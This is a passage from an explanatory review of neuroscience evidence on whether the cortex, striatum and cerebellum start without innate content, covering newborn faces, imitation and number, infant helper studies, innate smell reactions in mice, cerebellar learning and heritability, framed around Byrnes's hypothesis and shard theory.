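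Silencing alone would not be enough, because a region can be necessary without supplying the relevant knowledge, just as a computer needs a power supply to run a program. Researchers would also need to find neurons in the silenced region that distinguished the important situation from others before the animal could have learned the difference. For the looming disc, they would record from the lateral amygdala of mice that had never seen anything approach. If its neurons responded to an expanding disc but not a shrinking one, researchers would still have to rule out that the colliculus had sent the amygdala a signal that already distinguished the two.

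## What do human newborns know and prefer, and does their cortex supply it?

Human newborns can't walk or flee, so psychologists infer what they know from smaller movements, such as how long they look at a picture or how far they turn to follow it. The abilities inferred this way, like those of foals and chicks, count against learning from scratch only if they are real, unlearned and dependent on the cortex, striatum or cerebellum. Blumberg and Adolph (2023), in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, argue that the cortex can't be responsible for them because it doesn't control any movement at birth.

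### Can a newborn's cortex move its body?

In adults, neurons in the primary motor cortex fire just before a movement, and electrical stimulation there makes a limb move. But in 20-day-old rats, neurons in the forelimb area fire only after the limb has moved, in response to the feeling of movement. Stimulation begins to produce simple movements, such as extending the wrist, at about 25 days, although fibres from this area reach the spinal cord within a few days of birth. The red nucleus, a motor centre in the midbrain, develops much earlier. In one-week-old rats, its neurons already fire before the forelimb moves, and stimulating it produces movement.

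Cats are a better comparison because they are nearly as mature at birth as humans. In kittens younger than 60 days, stimulating the motor cortex produces movement at 5% of the sites tested. At 81 to 90 days, the figure is about 67%, as in adults.

Researchers can't put electrodes into healthy infants' brains, so the human evidence is less direct. A stroke in the cortex often paralyses an adult at once, but the motor disability from a similar stroke around birth typically can't be detected until at least six months later. Scalp electrodes pick up a characteristic signal from the parietal cortex before adults make a planned eye movement, but six-month-olds don't yet produce this signal. Blumberg and Adolph estimate that the human cortex begins to control movement between three and six months of age.

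The evidence from magnetic stimulation through the skull is harder to interpret. In their original article, Blumberg and Adolph wrote that the stimulation makes newborns move, but argued that a working connection doesn't prove the cortex uses it. In a later letter, *Infant action and cognition* (2023), they wrote that the stimulation triggers electrical activity in the arm muscles without moving the arm.

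Aslin, Fox and colleagues, in *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition*, objected that most of this evidence comes from rodents and that none of it directly shows that the human cortex is disconnected from the eyes. They added that the fibres from the motor cortex to the spinal cord are among the first in the brain to gain their insulating sheath. Blumberg and Adolph replied with data from macaques, whose motor cortex also starts to produce movement late. But they conceded that nobody had used cortical stimulation in any species to find out when the cortex gains control of the eyes. This is a serious gap because most research on what young infants know relies on where they look.

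Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, propose that the cortex weakly influences behaviour from the start and that this influence strengthens over the first year. They point out that brain scans of infants six months or younger show activity in all the major cortical networks. They acknowledge that their proposal, like Blumberg and Adolph's, goes well beyond the existing data.

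If Blumberg and Adolph are right, the newborn cortex contributes nothing to adaptive movement, which is close to the strongest version of the hypothesis. But this would support Byrnes less than it seems to, because a cortex that can't yet move the body might still contain useful wiring and fail his test only because its signals have no effect. The motor cortex also receives plenty of sensory input to learn from before it can control movement. In eight-day-old rats, the brainstem produces hundreds of thousands of twitches a day during sleep, and each one sends sensory signals back to the cortex.

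Cusack and colleagues suggest that this delay is useful. They propose that a human baby's senses work fairly well at birth, and that helplessness gives the baby time to learn, much as engineers train a large AI model on broad data before putting it to use (as summarised by Zettersten, Foushee and Goddu, 2025, in *'Helpless' infants are active, goal-directed agents*). Zettersten and colleagues object to the word "helpless" because infants actively pursue goals.

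### Faces in the first hour

In 1975, Goren, Sarty and Wu reported that newborns with a median age of nine minutes followed a moving drawing of a face more than a scrambled one or a blank outline. Most developmental psychologists disregarded the finding, partly because one-month-olds showed no such preference.

*CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) describes a replication with 24 healthy newborns, who were 37 minutes old on average. Each baby lay on an experimenter's lap while she moved a head-shaped card slowly to one side. She could see only the back of the card, so she didn't know which picture it showed. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees on average, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank outline through 21. The babies modestly preferred the face to the scrambled face, but most of the difference between the face and the blank outline came from having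 any pattern at all. They could have seen a few real faces before the test, but for less than an hour or so.

The team then showed still pictures to older infants and timed how long they looked. The 14 five-week-olds looked equally long at faces and scrambled faces, the 15 ten-week-olds looked longest at the face, and most of the 15 nineteen-week-olds looked least at it. Gradual learning can't easily explain a preference that is present at birth, missing at one month and present again at two.

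Morton and Johnson therefore proposed two mechanisms, modelled on Johnson's work with Gabriel Horn on imprinting in chicks. CONSPEC holds some inborn information about the structure of a face and turns the newborn towards anything that fits. CONLERN learns what particular faces look like, and does not influence where the baby looks until about two months of age. Johnson and Morton placed CONSPEC below the cortex and CONLERN in it. Byrnes proposes nearly the same arrangement for imprinting.

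Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014), in *The two-process theory of face processing*, review two decades of further evidence. In one experiment, newborns wore a patch over one eye and saw face-like patterns on either side of the uncovered eye's field of view. They preferred faces only on the outer side, which sends more of its signals to the subcortical route. Newborns also prefer an upright face only if its features are dark on a light background, as eyes and mouths usually are when light comes from above.

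Some researchers doubt that newborns have a face detector. According to the review *Face perception and processing in early infancy*, newborns may prefer faces because faces combine several general features they like, such as more detail in the top half than the bottom. Johnson and colleagues reply that such a preference would also have to depend on contrast and the shape's border, making it more complicated than it sounds. Either explanation is compatible with the argument about values, because a few dark blobs in a particular arrangement are the kind of sensory cue that Turner accepts genes can detect.

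*Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns* (Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues, 2019) challenged the subcortical explanation. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of babies one to four days old while simple patterns faded in and out at a slow, fixed rate. Brain activity at exactly that rate must be a response to the pattern, so the method doesn't depend on how the baby moves. The response was clearly stronger to an upright face-like pattern than to the same pattern upside down. Buiatti's online summary, *face processing in newborns*, traces the difference to a network mainly in the right hemisphere that partly overlaps with the one adults use for faces.

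If cortical neurons detect faces by themselves within days of birth, the cortex has useful wiring very early. But Kobylkov and Vallortigara (who co-authored the study) caution that scalp recordings locate the source of a signal only approximately. The babies had also had one to four days to look at faces.

Even a definite cortical response to faces could start outside the cortex. The superior colliculus, in the brainstem, sends signals to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus that connects to the visual cortex. Johnson and colleagues cite recordings from macaques in which some pulvinar neurons responded to face-like patterns in under 50 milliseconds, probably too soon for the signal to have come back from the cortex. If newborns have a similar pathway, their brainstem could be detecting the face and sending the result to the cortex. The study therefore shows that the cortex has access to information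 about faces in the first days of life, but not that the cortex supplied the information or that the baby's looking depends on it.

### Imitation

In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that newborns copy facial gestures such as sticking out the tongue. To do this, a baby who has never seen its own face would have to match what it sees to parts of its body that it can only feel, and then make the right movement.

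Oostenbroek and colleagues (2016) tested the same infants on 11 gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks and found no evidence of imitation. Meltzoff and colleagues re-analysed the data, found imitation of tongue protrusion, and argued that the other gestures were unsuitable for newborns. *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation* adds that most studies with negative results tested babies more than a week old, and that the great majority of studies in the first week reported imitation. Oostenbroek's infants were also in this older group, so the study is stronger evidence against imitation at several weeks than on the first day.

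Tongue protrusion is also the gesture easiest to explain without imitation. Johnson and colleagues cite a review of 18 gestures that found reliable imitation only for this one and suggested that babies may stick out their tongues at anything exciting. Blumberg and Adolph note that babies stick out their tongues without prompting, most often at birth and less and less over the next three months. Vincini, Jhang and colleagues (2017), in *Neonatal Imitation*, concluded that researchers had not settled whether newborns imitate.

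If newborn imitation exists, it may not need the cortex. Specific imitation of mouth opening has been observed in people with cerebral palsy who had little voluntary movement because of damage to the cortex. That makes imitation a poor candidate for inborn cortical knowledge, whether or not newborns imitate.

### Number and core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have "core knowledge", a small set of early systems for representing things such as objects, places, number and other people, and that adults continue to use these systems. Evidence from newborns matters because older infants have had months to learn.

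Izard and colleagues (2009) played newborns syllables repeated either four or 12 times, then showed them pictures of four or 12 objects. The newborns, aged one to four days according to the 2026 review *Number-action coupling across the lifespan*, looked longer at the picture that matched the number of sounds. The sounds and pictures had nothing obvious in common except quantity, so this is hard to explain as a preference for a particular shape or noise. *What do We Know about Neonatal Cognition?* (Streri, de Hevia and colleagues, 2013), a review that Izard co-wrote, classifies this kind of matching across the senses as a high-level ability.

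These babies had heard speech in the womb and had been looking at things for a few days. *Origins of Knowledge* argues that studies of humans can hardly establish whether such knowledge is learned, and recommends studying chicks instead.

It is also unclear which part of the brain does the matching. By three months, a change in the number of objects shown activates the parietal region that adults use for number. Blumberg and Adolph suggest that this activity may only reflect signals from the subcortical structures that control where the baby looks.

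Researchers have mistakenly attributed newborns' abilities to the cortex before. In the 1980s, researchers showed newborns bars at 45 degrees until they lost interest, and the newborns looked again when the bars changed to 135 degrees. Some concluded that newborns must be using the visual cortex, because they believed that only the cortex had neurons tuned to angles. Researchers have since found such neurons in the superior colliculus and the retina. Recordings of cortical responses in human infants suggest that the visual cortex becomes selective for angle only at about six weeks.

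Blumberg and Adolph conclude that either newborns' behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they know, or their knowledge is subcortical and so not continuous with adult thinking. But subcortical knowledge could still be continuous with adult thinking if adults keep using the same system, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence that number engages subcortical areas in adults too. Byrnes could therefore accept an inborn sense of number, as long as it belongs to the brainstem and the cortex learns from it.

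Spelke's position is compatible with the hypothesis to that extent. It would conflict if the core systems were cortical circuits that worked before any activity had shaped them, but looking experiments can't show that they are. The 25 commentaries on her book that Spelke (2024) answered in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* still raised questions about the origins of knowledge and the border between core knowledge and perception.

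### Do infants prefer those who help?

A preference for kindness in young infants would matter directly for how values form. In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed six- and ten-month-old infants a shape with eyes, the Climber, that tried and failed to get up a steep hill. A Helper bumped it up from below and a Hinderer bumped it down. When the infants could reach for one of the two, most in both age groups chose the Helper. They also preferred the Helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the Hinderer. A later study extended the result to three-month-olds by measuring where they looked.

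A six-month-old could have learned to prefer helpers from half a year of being fed, picked up and comforted, so even a robust result at that age wouldn't establish that the preference is inborn. The three-month-olds had less experience, but Blumberg and Adolph doubt that the cortex controls looking at that age.

The infants may also have been responding to something simpler than help. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* pointed out that conspicuous physical events accompanied the characters' actions, such as the Climber bouncing up and down after the Helper pushed it to the top. Infants might like whichever character they associate with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested this by comparing the effect of bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the Climber looked towards its goal. She reported that the infants' preference depended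 on the direction of the Climber's gaze. This supports her interpretation that they were responding to help, because the Climber can be helped to the top only if it is trying to get there.

Other laboratories have had trouble finding the preference at all:

| Study | Age of infants | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) | 6 and 10 months | Hill, reaching | Most chose the Helper |
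| Hamlin and Wynn (2011) | 9 months | Opening a box, reaching | 75% chose the Helper |
| Salvadori and colleagues (2015) | Repeated the 2011 study | Opening a box, reaching | Two attempts, no replication |
| Schlingloff and colleagues (2020) | 14 to 16 months | Hill, animated video, reaching | 16 of 32 chose the Helper |

Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed to replicate the preference with two separate groups of experimenters, one of which followed the original procedure as closely as possible. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin and still got exactly the result expected from chance. A project across many laboratories, led by Kelsey Lucca and published in 2025, also failed to replicate the preference.

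Defenders of the preference for helpers argue that the failures to find it may be due to the method. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors* (2026) found the preference in a scene with a ball. It suggests that the effect may be larger there than in the hill and box scenes, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. In a second experiment, infants of the same age had difficulty judging characters who helped on one occasion and hindered on another.

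Those explanations are plausible, but the claim they leave is narrower than the original. The hill experiment was the main evidence that infants judge others by how they treat third parties, and it has not held up well. The newer result comes from 11-month-olds, who have had plenty of time to learn that helpful people are worth attending to. An inborn moral concept in the cortex would be strong evidence against Byrnes and shard theory, but these studies are not good evidence that one exists.

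### Children with almost no cortex

In a rare condition called hydranencephaly, a stroke or another problem before or around birth destroys nearly all of the cortex, and fluid fills the space. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* (2007) describes how the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with several families to observe their children, who were aged one to five and lacked about 80% of their brains.

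Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, used the condition to argue that the upper brainstem can support a form of consciousness. The children he describes are severely disabled but awake and responsive. They smile and laugh, fuss when displeased, and react differently to familiar people and surroundings. If he is right, pleasure, distress and some liking for other people do not require a cortex, which is what Byrnes would expect if the hypothalamus and brainstem supply innate reward.

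This evidence is limited because some cortex often survives, and what remains may still function. The rest of the brain may also have compensated, as with the cats and rats that had lost their cortex. Much of the evidence comes from families and carers, who know the children best but may read more into a smile than a stranger would. Aleman (2014), who surveyed caregivers with Merker, treats whether the children have experiences at all as an urgent question because of their medical care.

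The children must have learned to respond to familiar people, because nobody is born knowing a particular carer. Unless the remaining cortex stores what they learned, some other part of the brain must be able to learn.

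## Do the striatum and the cerebellum also start without useful content?

Neuroscientists widely agree that the striatum and the cerebellum learn, so either could store what children with almost no cortex come to know about their carers. Byrnes also argues that neither does anything useful until it has learned. He bases this on uniformity for the striatum and largely on random wiring for the cerebellum, so the two claims need separate tests.

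### How the striatum learns

Most neurons in the striatum are medium spiny neurons. Each receives thousands of inputs, mainly from the cortex and thalamus, and inhibits neurons in the pallidum or the midbrain that fire steadily and hold back movement. In the simplest case, a group of medium spiny neurons briefly silences some of these neurons, which releases one action while the others stay blocked.

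On the standard account, a synapse on a medium spiny neuron changes strength when the input and the receiving neuron both fire while dopamine is above or below its usual level. When a monkey unexpectedly gets juice, its dopamine neurons fire in a burst. If a light always comes before the juice, the neurons come to fire at the light instead, and if the juice then fails to arrive, they pause. Dopamine therefore tracks the difference between the reward the animal expected and the reward it got, and that difference determines which synapses strengthen.

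Byrnes proposes that medium spiny neurons throughout the extended striatum do a form of supervised learning, like the salivation predictor that adjusts itself whenever food reaches the mouth. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he infers that the whole extended striatum runs a similar learning algorithm because it grows from one embryonic structure, an idea he credits mainly to the anatomist Lennart Heimer, and because medium spiny neurons seem to occur everywhere in it. He admits there is no literature on "striatal uniformity" and suspects he was the first to write the phrase down.

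This argument is weaker than the one for the cortex. As with cortical areas, two regions could share a learning rule and still start with different, useful connection strengths. Byrnes also can't appeal to random mixing for the striatum, because he thinks it has only one layer of learning and no stage that scrambles its inputs.

A better argument is that if experience has decided which cortical neurons represent what, genes can't set the right strengths in advance for the connections from those neurons to the striatum. This doesn't apply to signals that have the same meaning in every animal, such as those that come almost straight from the nose. If the striatum has innate content, it should be in the parts that receive such signals, or in parts that control movements every member of the species makes.

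### Grooming in a fixed order

Rats and mice spend up to half of their waking time grooming. *Unilateral Lesion of Dopamine Neurons Induces Grooming Asymmetry in the Mouse* describes grooming as innate and says it often follows a strict sequence, in which the animal starts with its nose, moves to its head, licks its flanks, and finishes with its genitals and tail.

The striatum is important for keeping to this order. Cromwell and Berridge (1996), in *Implementation of Action Sequences by a Neostriatal Site*, mapped which lesions in rats disturbed the sequence. Damage only a millimetre across was enough if it fell within a crucial area towards the front, top and outer side of the striatum.

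Recordings suggest that neurons in this area respond to the order of the movements as well as to the movements themselves. *Coding of serial order by neostriatal neurons* (Aldridge and Berridge, 1998) reports that only 14% of the striatal neurons tracked simple properties of the movements. Neurons fired more during the fixed sequence than when the rat made similar movements in another order. Firing rose by 116% in the crucial area, compared with 30% in a lower, more central part of the striatum.

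The striatum could hold the sequence, having either learned or inherited it, or circuits lower in the brain could generate the sequence while the striatum makes it more reliable. Surgical cuts at successively lower levels of the brain progressively degrade the sequence, which suggests that no single structure holds all of it. *Sequential super-stereotypy of an instinctive fixed action pattern in hyper-dopaminergic mutant mice* reports that mice with excess dopamine follow the sequence more rigidly than normal mice do. This fits the second possibility, because the extra dopamine would then strengthen a pattern that already exists.

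The striatum may also influence when an animal grooms at all. Minkowicz and colleagues (2023), in *Striatal ensemble activity in an innate naturalistic behavior*, note that grooming is a low-priority activity that fills the time left by more urgent ones, and that the striatum also helps to order behaviour on this longer timescale. Markowitz (2023), in *A groom with a view*, summarises their result as showing that striatal cells collectively represent key aspects of grooming. But the cells may have learned to track this innate behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the striatum starts with useful content.

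These findings are compatible with learning from scratch if a lower circuit produces a rough sequence and the striatum learns to stabilise it. An animal that grooms for hours a day has plenty of practice from which to learn. Evidence would count against Byrnes if it showed that the striatum is necessary for the first complete sequence a pup performs, and that striatal neurons already favour the correct order at that point. Damaging the striatum of an experienced animal can't show this.

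### Hunting and the central amygdala

The amygdala is hard to classify because its parts have different origins. Byrnes assigns some to the cortex and others to the extended striatum. He complains that early anatomists gave one name to neurons that have little in common except their location.

Han and colleagues (2017) studied the central amygdala, one of the brain areas Byrnes is most confident learn from scratch. Activating neurons there made mice attack both insects and artificial prey, according to the review *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting*. *Circuits for State-Dependent Modulation of Locomotion* reports that their output to the periaqueductal gray, the midbrain region that also starts escape, made mice begin hunting sooner and move faster. A second output, to the lower brainstem, increased chewing and adjusted the neck muscles for feeding.

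The amygdala seems to strengthen the animal's response to prey without issuing the hunting movements itself, so these results don't clearly show an innate hunting programme in a region thought to learn. *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* notes that stimulating the amygdala's route to the midbrain produced hunting only when prey or something resembling it was present. *Periaqueductal gray neurons encode the sequential motor program in hunting behavior* places the sequence of search, chase, attack and eating in the midbrain. Other routes reach the same region, including one from the hypothalamus described in *Lateral Hypothalamus Calcium/Calmodulin-Dependent Protein Kinase II α Neurons Encode Novelty-Seeking Signals*.

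Byrnes's scheme also predicts that artificial stimulation should trigger hunting. In his view, genes fix where a predictor's output goes, and the predictor learns when to produce it, so a laser that turns on the output bypasses the learned part. To refute him, researchers would need to find central amygdala neurons that distinguish prey from other objects in a mouse that has never met any, and show that its first hunt depends on them. It also isn't clear that the stimulated neurons are specialised for hunting, since the central amygdala also controls ordinary eating and drinking, and *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* leaves open whether the same cells do both.

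### Unlearned reactions to smells

Smell is a much harder case for Byrnes. Each sensory neuron in the main part of a mouse's nose carries one type of odour receptor, and neurons with the same type send their fibres to the same two spots in the olfactory bulb. The bulb's fibres spread through the piriform cortex with no obvious spatial pattern, but those to the cortical amygdala, which is part of the cortex in Byrnes's sense, reach roughly the same places in every mouse.

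In *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, Root, Denny and colleagues (2014) put mice in a four-quadrant chamber and blew an odour into one quadrant. Mice avoided a compound from fox secretions, were attracted to a component of rose oil, and ignored most other odours. The researchers then used light to silence the fibres from the olfactory bulb where they enter the cortical amygdala, leaving the bulb's other connections working.

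In a second experiment, the team genetically tagged the neurons that responded to a particular odour. Later, with no odour present, they switched those neurons on with light whenever the mouse entered one quadrant. The percentages of time below are converted from the index the team reported.

| Condition | Time in the chosen quadrant (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|
| Fox odour | 9% |
| Fox odour, input to cortical amygdala silenced | 23% |
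| Rose odour | 37% |
| Rose odour, input to cortical amygdala silenced | 23% |
| No odour, neurons tagged by fox odour switched on | 13% |
| No odour, neurons tagged by rose odour switched on | 36% |
| No odour, neurons tagged by a neutral odour switched on | 26% |

Silencing the cortical amygdala's own neurons had much the same effect on avoidance of the fox odour. Mice resumed their normal reactions once the light was off. Only 4% of the neurons tagged by the rose odour responded to the fox odour.

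The silencing results are stronger evidence than the activation results, because the mice had to smell an odour before the researchers could tag the neurons, so the activation experiment can't entirely exclude learning. Laboratory mice avoid fox odour without ever having met a fox, and the silencing results suggest that the cortical amygdala does something useful on the first occasion that the rest of the brain can't do alone.

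The piriform cortex behaves as Byrnes would expect. Root and colleagues cite experiments in which switching on an arbitrary set of piriform neurons affected behaviour only after the animal had learned to associate that activity with something. Mice can also learn to fear an odour without the innate route. *Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* describes mice that lacked the upper part of the olfactory bulb and no longer feared the fox odour, but could learn to fear it if it came with an injection that made them ill.

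### How a coarse map can carry a reaction

Howe, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied how the cortical amygdala produces opposite reactions in *Control of innate olfactory valence by segregated cortical amygdala circuits*. Stimulating the front of the region made mice avoid a quadrant, and stimulating the back attracted them to it. Neurons at the front connect more strongly to the medial amygdala, while those at the back connect more strongly to the nucleus accumbens, part of the extended striatum.

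They also tagged the neurons that the fox odour activated, then switched on only those at the back. The mice approached, even though the odour itself repels them. A neuron's effect on behaviour therefore depends more on its location than on which odour activated it.

Silencing the neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens abolished attraction to the rose odour but left avoidance of the fox odour intact. Silencing those that project to the medial amygdala weakened avoidance but left attraction intact. The team tested only one attractive and one repellent odour this way, so the division may not hold for all odours.

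In recordings from 345 neurons in 13 mice, however, the combined activity of many neurons was enough to identify the odour but not to tell attractive odours from repellent ones. Neither end of the region responded more to either kind. The Simons Foundation's *Surprising Codes for Innate Behavior* describes earlier recordings in which the cortical amygdala and piriform cortex also encoded odours in similar ways, despite their different wiring. Howe and colleagues suggest that whether an odour attracts or repels depends on the balance between the two groups of output neurons it activates. They haven't shown that this balance differs between the odours, and the 13 mice had their heads fixed, so they couldn't approach or flee.

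If the proposal is right, genes only need to guide fibres from the olfactory bulb to roughly the right places and connect the two ends of the region to different targets, without specifying individual synapses. Byrnes allows genes to lay down large-scale wiring of this kind but assumes it is useless until learning has filled in the details, whereas here the wiring appears to be enough to make a mouse run from a fox.

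The attraction could still be learned, because the mice were adults that had smelled plenty of food. Their nucleus accumbens might have learned from other odours how to respond to signals from the back of the region. Repeating the experiments on pups that had smelled very little would test this.

### Byrnes's doubts about smell

Byrnes has worried about this problem himself. In *I'm confused about innate smell neuroanatomy* (2023), he says he expects each sense to send one copy of its signals to the Learning Subsystem and another to the Steering Subsystem, as the eyes and the tongue do. For smell, he couldn't find a well-established route in mammals from the olfactory bulb to the hypothalamus or brainstem that avoids the cortex and amygdala.

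He gave three possibilities, which could overlap. He thought there was a 60% chance that, after more reading, he would decide the medial amygdala belongs in the Steering Subsystem. He gave a 50% chance that the bulb connects directly to the hypothalamus or brainstem. At the time he had found only one paper on such connections, and it concerned neurons probably involved in hunger. He gave a 20% chance to something else.

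Later updates added candidates. Some unusual spots in the rodent olfactory bulb seem to specialise in odours such as those of predators, and they connect to an area he already counted as part of the Steering Subsystem. In August 2024 he found a second report of direct connections to the hypothalamus.

None of these fully accounts for the experiments on the cortical amygdala. When the researchers silenced only the fibres entering the cortical amygdala, a direct route from the bulb to the hypothalamus should still have worked, yet the mice almost stopped avoiding the fox odour. Reclassifying the medial amygdala isn't enough either, because the cortical amygdala sends it signals.

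Byrnes's most promising idea is that striatum-like areas such as the medial amygdala might run a learning algorithm that starts as a plain relay, passing each input to a matching output until learning changes the mapping. This would explain how an innate reaction could pass through a region that can also learn. But a relay that passes on a useful signal is already useful before learning, so it doesn't meet his own definition of learning from scratch. Accepting the idea would leave only a weaker claim about the striatum, that it adds nothing of its own until it has learned.

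The evidence on the medial amygdala fits the idea that it is a relay. According to *The neural circuits of innate fear*, it conveys chemical signals to a set of nuclei in the hypothalamus that are the core of the response to predators. Inhibiting those nuclei impairs defence, and artificially activating them promotes it.

The cortical amygdala is harder to fit into Byrnes's account. Howe and colleagues found that its front resembles the medial amygdala in gene activity, while its back resembles the piriform cortex. Byrnes could reasonably move the front into the Steering Subsystem along with the medial amygdala. But the back, which draws mice towards the rose odour, looks like the kind of cortex he is sure learns from scratch.

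*Human Primary Olfactory Amygdala Subregions Form Distinct Functional Networks* notes that the role of the cortical amygdala in human smell is still unclear. Odours are also sensory cues, and Turner accepts that genes can specify reactions to such cues, so an innate reaction to fox odour doesn't show that a reaction to being cheated could be innate.

The evidence on the amygdala is mixed. The cortical amygdala is the clearest exception to Byrnes's hypothesis, and the medial amygdala is probably a relay, even if it also learns. The evidence on hunting is compatible with the central amygdala learning from scratch. The lateral amygdala's role in the response to a looming disc remains unclear.

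In the rest of the striatum, learning from scratch is plausible where the input comes from learned concepts in the cortex, but unproven elsewhere. Nobody has shown that the striatum has any behaviour built in from the start. But the nucleus accumbens and the medial amygdala seem to pass on unlearned reactions, so the claim that the whole extended striatum starts without useful content is probably too strong.

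### How the cerebellum learns to blink

David Marr and James Albus independently proposed a theory of the cerebellum around 1970, and Masao Ito later gathered much of the experimental support for it. Mossy fibres carry signals about the senses, the body and intended movements into the cerebellum, where they contact granule cells. Each granule cell receives input from only about four mossy fibres. It sends out a long, thin fibre that crosses the flat, fan-shaped branches of many Purkinje cells, and one Purkinje cell may receive input from more than 100,000 granule cells.

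A Purkinje cell adds up these inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its synapse. The total is w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …, where g₁, g₂ and so on are the activities of the granule cells and w₁, w₂ and so on are the synaptic strengths. Purkinje cells inhibit the deep cerebellar nuclei, which carry most of the cerebellum's output, so a higher total reduces that output.

Each adult Purkinje cell also receives one climbing fibre from the inferior olive, in the brainstem. Climbing fibres fire when something goes wrong, such as an unexpected touch. When one fires, the synapses from granule cells that were active shortly before become weaker. Albus predicted this weakening and Ito later found it, whereas Marr had expected the synapses to strengthen.

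Eyeblink conditioning is an example of what the circuit does. A researcher plays a tone to a rabbit and, a fraction of a second later, blows a puff of air at its eye. From the first trial, the rabbit blinks at the puff because of a brainstem reflex. After many pairings, it also blinks at the tone, and its eye closes just as the puff arrives.

The tone reaches the cerebellum along mossy fibres and activates different granule cells early and late in the tone. The puff makes the climbing fibre fire, which weakens the synapses from the granule cells active at about that moment. On later trials, the Purkinje cell's total input drops just before the puff is due, so it inhibits the deep nuclei less, and the eye closes. Damage to the relevant deep nucleus abolishes the learned blink but not the reflex blink to the puff.

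The brainstem supplies a useful response and an error signal, and the cerebellum learns when to trigger the response early. Byrnes proposes this division of labour for the whole brain. That doesn't mean everything the cerebellum does begins this way.

### Why random mixing would force learning

Byrnes's main argument for the cerebellum starts from pattern separation, the spreading of a few input signals over many more neurons. Suppose two situations share 80% of their active mossy fibres, and a granule cell fires only if all four of its inputs are active. If each cell's inputs are random, only about 41% (0.8⁴) of the cells active in the first situation will be active in the second. If the situations share half their active fibres, the overlap falls to about 6%. A Purkinje cell can then learn to respond to one situation without much change in its response to the other.

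An engineer would call this a very wide hidden layer with fixed random weights, and would normally prefer a smaller layer that could learn. Byrnes suggests that the wasteful design evolved because neurons have difficulty passing error signals back through several layers. A single layer is easy to train, since every synapse can follow the same simple rule. With enough random mixtures, some will be useful by chance, and the learning layer can use those and ignore the rest.

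He then asks which nearby fibres each granule cell connects to. A cell that connects to four of 30 fibres has 27,405 possible combinations. If the combination is random, the same synapse onto a Purkinje cell would carry a different mixture of signals in every animal, so evolution could not select a useful starting strength for it. The cerebellum would have to keep learning from scratch, even if an inborn skill would help.

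The best experimental support Byrnes cites comes from the fruit fly. Kenyon cells in its mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells, mix odour signals much as granule cells do. Genetically identical flies have different Kenyon cell wiring, so genes can't specify each connection. Byrnes acknowledges that the mixing isn't uniform, because some inputs are more likely than others to meet on the same cell. He says he isn't sure about the corresponding evidence in vertebrates, so for the human cerebellum the claim depends more on theory and on the size of the genome.

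Even if the wiring were partly non-random, with granule cells favouring certain combinations of fibres, a Purkinje cell would still have to learn what most of its inputs meant. For skills to be inborn, the wiring would have to be predictable enough for genes to match particular granule cells with particular connection strengths.

Jan's objection about the cortex, that genes can arrange useful output through the large-scale map, applies here too. Even if all of a Purkinje cell's synapses begin equally strong, its total input still rises and falls with the overall activity of nearby fibres. Genes could route signals about balance to one part of the cerebellum and signals from the face to another, and each part would then produce a crude but predictable response without learning. Random mixing rules out an inherited response to one particular combination of signals, but it still allows the kind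 of coarse wiring that seems to work in the cortical amygdala.

Mossy fibres also send branches directly to the deep nuclei, bypassing the granule cells. Those connections could hold innate content without contradicting the argument from randomness. That would be an exception to the hypothesis if the deep nuclei count as part of the learning system, but not if they count only as the target of its output.

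### Life without a cerebellum

A few people are born with little or no cerebellum, a structure that normally contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons. They typically walk and speak late and move clumsily, but Byrnes points out that people can live independently and hold down a job without one. This suggests that any inborn abilities in the cerebellum aren't essential, which fits the idea that it improves skills run by other parts of the brain.

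People born without a cerebellum provide indirect evidence, because they have had their whole lives to find other ways of doing what it normally does. Their ability to manage without one also doesn't show what a healthy cerebellum contributes on the first day of life.

Learning from scratch is nonetheless better supported for the cerebellum than for the striatum, at least for the layer of granule and Purkinje cells. The circuit has an identifiable error signal and site of learning, and in the best-studied example it refines a response that the brainstem produces. But researchers lack a test at the start of life. Silencing the cerebellum as a newborn guinea pig takes its first steps would show whether it already contributes to walking, and blocking the climbing fibres before birth would show whether that contribution had to be learned.

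## How can personality, intelligence and moral values be heritable if the cortex learns from scratch?

Behaviour genetics studies how far genes account for differences between individuals, and its findings seem to count against learning from scratch. Identical twins resemble each other in personality, intelligence and politics more than fraternal twins do, while the home they grew up in seems to have little lasting effect. In 2022 Geoffrey Miller used these findings to criticise shard theory, which holds that people acquire their values through reward and experience. Shard theorists have to explain why genes account for so much of the variation in those values and upbringing for so little.

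### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is associated with genetic differences between its members. It runs from 0 to 1. Byrnes explains it in *Heritability* by imagining that everyone in the world had the same DNA. Eye colour would vary much less than it does now, height somewhat less, and native language just as much. The heritability of these traits is therefore high, medium and zero, respectively.

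A trait's heritability tells us little about how the trait develops. Genes build arms, but the number of arms a person has is hardly heritable, because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions come from accidents. Divorce is heritable because genes influence temperament and looks, which affect marriages, though nobody thinks that genes contain a description of marriage. Genes can even affect a trait through other people's prejudices. In an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, a society neglects and bullies children with red hair, who then do badly on intelligence tests. A geneticist studying that society would find that the genes for red hair are associated with low scores.

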